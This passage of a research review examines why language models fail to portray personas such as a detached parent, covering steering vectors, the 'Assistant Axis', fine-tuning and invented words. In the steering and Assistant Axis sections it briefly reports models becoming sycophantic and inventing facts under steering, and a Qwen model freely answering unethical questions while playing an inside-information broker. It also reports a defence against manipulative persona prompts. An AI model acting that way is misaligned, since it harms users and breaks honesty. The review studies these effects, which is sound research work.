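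These results count against the strong claim that models have no grasp of abstract qualities, but they do not rule out a weaker one. A model asked to be "detached" may first come up with related words such as "aloof" and "distant", whereas a person might remember an uncle who kept reading the newspaper. Those words would help the model fill in a questionnaire but give it little to do in a scene. However, the study tested lists of associations, not performances.

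### Knowing a pattern without showing it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use concepts that they can define. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. With concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

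Their explanation is that models may misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any person whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way can pass the keystone and still have the wrong *f*. For detachment, the questionnaires described earlier are keystones. If a person answers all of them as a detached parent would, that person could presumably also say how such a parent reacts to a failed test, but we can't safely infer the same about a model.

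Rhyme schemes have right answers, and these models are now old. Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, studied something closer to personality. In groups of people, leaders say "we" and "us" more often than other members do, and "I" and "me" less often. The differences are small. In the human study that Deng and Mihalcea copied, words like "I" made up 4.3% of leaders' words and 5.6% of other members' words.

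They put models into 41 groups of four, made one member of each group the leader, and had the groups rank proposals for improving a company's customer service. They repeated this with four persona prompts from earlier research. Separately, they asked each model whether leaders use each kind of pronoun more, subordinates do, or there is no difference, presenting the three answers in six orders. The table shows how often a model knew each pattern and how many prompts it showed that pattern with.

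| Model | "I": known (of 6) | "I": shown (of 4) | "We": known (of 6) | "We": shown (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 123B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Deng and Mihalcea cite Llama 70B as a model that recognizes the patterns without producing them. But the six questions for each pronoun differ only in the order of the answers, so a model that always picked "subordinate" would get all six right for "I" and none for "we", as Llama did. Qwen2.5 14B is a better example because it nearly always answered correctly for both pronouns but produced neither pattern with any prompt.

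A missing link between role and action explains this result better than the assistant default does, because developers have no obvious reason to discourage a subordinate from saying "I". But if the models had only failed to connect the role with the action, explicitly telling them to use certain pronouns more often should have helped, and the human pattern still didn't appear. Having GPT-4o reflect and plan before speaking made the results worse, whereas a step between trait and action had helped in some of the experiments described earlier.

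Pronoun use is also a strange standard for judging a performance. Deng and Mihalcea point out that people can't consciously control their pronouns for long, so a good actor playing a manager might fail this test too. If an actor playing a detached father kept asking questions, an audience would notice that long before it noticed how often he said "I".

### Changing the model's state instead of its instructions

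Activation steering is one way to test the third explanation, because it can push a model towards a trait without any description in the prompt. A common method uses persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract such a vector automatically from only a plain-language description of the trait.

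Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. A model answers the same questions under two contrasting prompts, for example one that asks for detachment and one that asks for warmth. At a chosen layer (a stage of its processing), its state is a long list of numbers. The researcher averages these lists over all the answers to each prompt and subtracts:

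v = h̄(detached) − h̄(warm)

Suppose a state had only two numbers, averaging (2, 5) for the detached answers and (6, 2) for the warm ones. The vector is the first average minus the second, or (−4, 3). The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their topics.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the state *h* as the model writes:

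h′ = h + β × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of the vector, which is 5 in the example, and β sets the strength. With β = 5, every state moves by (−4, 3), and with β = −5 it moves the same distance towards warmth. Ma and colleagues use the vector to measure a model, not to steer it. If a neutral prompt gave an average state of (5, 3), the model would be 28% of the way from warm to detached.

Steering can make a model's text worse. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for making Llama 3.1 8B express an emotion, such as anger or joy. They checked whether its writing showed the emotion and whether it chose that emotion when asked how it felt. A language model also scored the text's fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. Without steering, fluency was 5.0 and coherence was 4.7.

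| Method | Emotion in the writing | Emotion reported | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in all layers, moderate | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, strong | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional sentences | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

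Only the strong vector beat the prompt, and it left the text barely coherent. With the moderate vector, the model wrote emotionally but almost never reported the emotion, whereas models with persona prompts often claim a trait without acting on it. A model's description of itself can therefore differ from its behaviour in either direction.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that steering had side effects. Models steered towards joy became easier to mislead with false statements and less careful about privacy. Models steered towards anger became more toxic but less likely to leak private information.

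Results for personality are similar. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had pairs of models talk for ten turns, each with a random Big Five profile, and asked people which speaker showed more of a given trait. With Llama 3 8B, people chose correctly 73.3% of the time when the profiles were in the prompt and 78.5% when the researchers used steering vectors, but steering lowered the conversations' naturalness ratings from 74.4 to 20.2 out of 100. The prompts gave the traits as scores, so a fuller description might have worked better.

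If the model could carry out the instruction but its default were overpowering it, bypassing the instruction should have produced a clear gain with few side effects. It didn't in these small models. The vectors may be part of the reason. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research in which Big Five directions detected a trait well but produced it less well, and other research in which the directions for different traits overlapped. A vector for detachment might therefore also add some gloom or hostility. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, steering increased sycophancy and made-up facts more than prompting did.

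### Moving away from the Assistant

A more direct test would weaken the default. Lu and colleagues calculated an "Assistant Axis" by taking a model's average state when it answered as itself and subtracting its average state across all the characters it had fully adopted. They then steered three models away from the Assistant while prompting them to play ordinary roles, such as an economist or a lawyer.

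Without steering, models often accepted such a role but still identified themselves as AI systems. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With more, its answers became cryptic, and the other two models produced mystical, poetic prose. The default was evidently competing with the prompt, as the third explanation requires. But these questions tested only whether a model takes on an identity, through its name and origins, so they don't show whether it acts out a trait.

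Moving away from the Assistant also doesn't make a model detached. The far end of the axis includes bards, ghosts and hermits, so a model still needs a description of which one to play. It can also stay warm. In one conversation with a lonely user, Qwen drifted far from the Assistant and wrote, "I will be with you forever".

A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and requests for practical help could undo a persona. In one case, Qwen played a broker of inside information and freely answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its state returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. This supports the earlier suspicion that homework questions made it harder for Mixtral to play the uninvolved parent.

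Lu and colleagues also developed a method for keeping models near the Assistant. If a model's state falls below a set level on the axis, the software raises it to that level and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. This cut harmful responses to manipulative persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. However, using the method on a commercial model might make it harder for the model to play a cold father.

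### Training on dialogue instead of prompting

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used models trained on Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores to help write 100,000 short dialogues. They then trained two Llama 3 models on the dialogues and compared them with the same models given persona prompts.

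Training most clearly helped the smaller model portray low agreeableness, which goes against the assistant default. On a five-point questionnaire, the model scored 2.4 with a prompt and 1.2 after training. For the 70B model, the prompt did slightly better than training, at 1.5 compared with 1.6. A larger model may need less help, at least with describing itself, which is what the questionnaire measures.

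Prompting harmed the 70B model's reasoning more than training did. Its average over several tests was 54.5 with no personality, about 50 with persona prompts and about 60 after training on the dialogues. The drop from prompting was largest for some unlikely personas. Prompting the model to be introverted reduced its average on maths from 59.8 to 33.4, while the trained introvert scored 64.7. The prompted model may have skipped its working, as a quiet character might, but the researchers did not establish this.

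*FATE-5* hints at why training can help. Cho and colleagues trained a small network on dialogues and questionnaire answers to turn a Big Five profile into 64 artificial "words" at the start of the prompt. They then trained the model to sound more natural. People identified the stronger trait 78.7% of the time and rated naturalness at 67.8, far above steering. Without the questionnaires, LLM judges identified the trait only 51.3% of the time, down from 75.3% and close to guessing. Learning to answer questions about a trait had made the trait recognisable in conversation. This suggests that training can build the link between description and behaviour that is missing according to the second explanation, although the questionnaires may just have given the network a clearer signal than the dialogues did.

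Fine-tuning also seems to help a model express a character's views as well as its identity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models given a system prompt always adopted the character's identity, but their agreement with the character's view of the world averaged only 59.0. After fine-tuning, it averaged 86.8. Internally, the models hardly came any closer to treating the character's false beliefs as true, so they had learned to speak for the character without sharing those beliefs, much as a human actor does.

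### A new word for a behaviour

If a model can behave in a certain way but no familiar word reliably triggers that behaviour, one remedy is to invent a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by examples of the behaviour they wanted. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model.

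Researchers trained a separate new word for each of seven behaviours. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for "short" averaged 90. The new word for "short" closed 105% of that gap, making Gemma's answers slightly shorter than the examples. The words for flattery and single-sentence answers closed 103% and 98% of their gaps, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. Gemma could evidently already write short answers and needed only the right signal. This fits the earlier evidence that "limited" is a poor instruction for a model that can count words, whatever first caused its long answers.

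The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although it had never seen them defined. It said that one word, which had been trained on deliberately wrong answers, meant incomplete or incoherent replies that were "like a digital shrug", a description that would also fit an uninvolved parent.

Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions, which another model had summarised from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the new words themselves (92%). Single synonyms did much worse, and some were odd. For the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to 16, and cut the typical reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack"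 a machine-only synonym, because people would not take it to mean "brief".

Some synonyms may partly reflect where training started, not just what the model learned. Training starts from an existing embedding, which for short answers was that of "accurate". Gemma's synonyms for the new word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Still, asking for a "precise" answer closed 48% of the gap.

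Nobody has reported training a word for detachment. Doing so would require examples of detached replies, and whoever chose them would be deciding what the word meant. Writing a longer description may be easier, since ordinary English worked almost as well once it was specific enough.

### Which explanation fits which failure

The models' default assistant behavior best explains why the parents they play are too warm and too helpful. The errors are in the predicted direction, models return to the Assistant persona when they get practical requests, and training on people's preferences made one model worse at playing immoral characters. The default also explains part of the drift in long conversations, though a model may drift because nothing in the recent messages relates to the description. A missing concept can't be the cause of this drift, because the models with ADHD personas kept describing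 their symptoms accurately while showing fewer of them.

The cause is less clear for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which described itself as a dismissing companion but still gave comfort. Either it couldn't turn the description into replies or it couldn't overcome its default, and the experiment doesn't show which.

A missing link between description and behavior is more plausible when the model's default behavior doesn't obviously explain the failure. For example, models that accepted fewer unfair offers when told to be open weren't falling back on helpfulness. They may not have known what psychologists had found about openness, or may have known and not used it, but nobody asked them. A weak link could also explain why the persona talked less after researchers removed the concrete words from its description, if the unfamiliar wording wasn't the cause.

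The default doesn't explain exaggeration. *PersonaArena* (2026) found that models struggled more with ordinary, hesitant people in everyday shopping scenes than with dramatic characters. Stronger models, including GPT-5.1, kept the scene coherent but overplayed one trait. They got the direction of the trait right but showed more of it than an ordinary person would. This gives the first explanation some force, because understanding a trait includes understanding how strongly it usually appears.

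Newer models may no longer fail in the cruder ways. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested models in simulated story worlds. Six models scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 for their characters' traits, compared with 79 for a model without the character descriptions, and their scores changed by less than five points during a story. But the scores came from interviews with the characters, so a model may score as well for describing a trait as for acting on it.

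### Whether "understanding" adds anything

A sceptic could say that separating failures of understanding from failures of control is pointless, because understanding a word just means using it reliably. On this view, a model that defines "detached" perfectly and then comforts the child doesn't fully understand the word, and it has no hidden knowledge that it is failing to use. The framework of Mancoridis and colleagues comes close to this position, since under it a model counts as having a concept only if it is right about every example.

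The objection is a good reason to distrust easy evidence, because a correct definition or multiple-choice answer shows that a model can do that task and perhaps little else. But the three explanations can be stated without the word "understanding", since they differ over which tasks a model can do and which changes would help with the rest. When GPT-4o recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme, it could have rejected them and tried again. A second attempt wouldn't help a model that couldn't tell whether lines rhymed. Similarly, a theatre critic may recognise a wooden performance but be unable to give a better one, and few would conclude that the critic doesn't know what good acting is.

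Perfect reliability is also the wrong standard for a word like "detached", because trained observers disagree about what counts as detached. The framework assumes that there is one correct way to sort the examples, as there is for a rhyme scheme.
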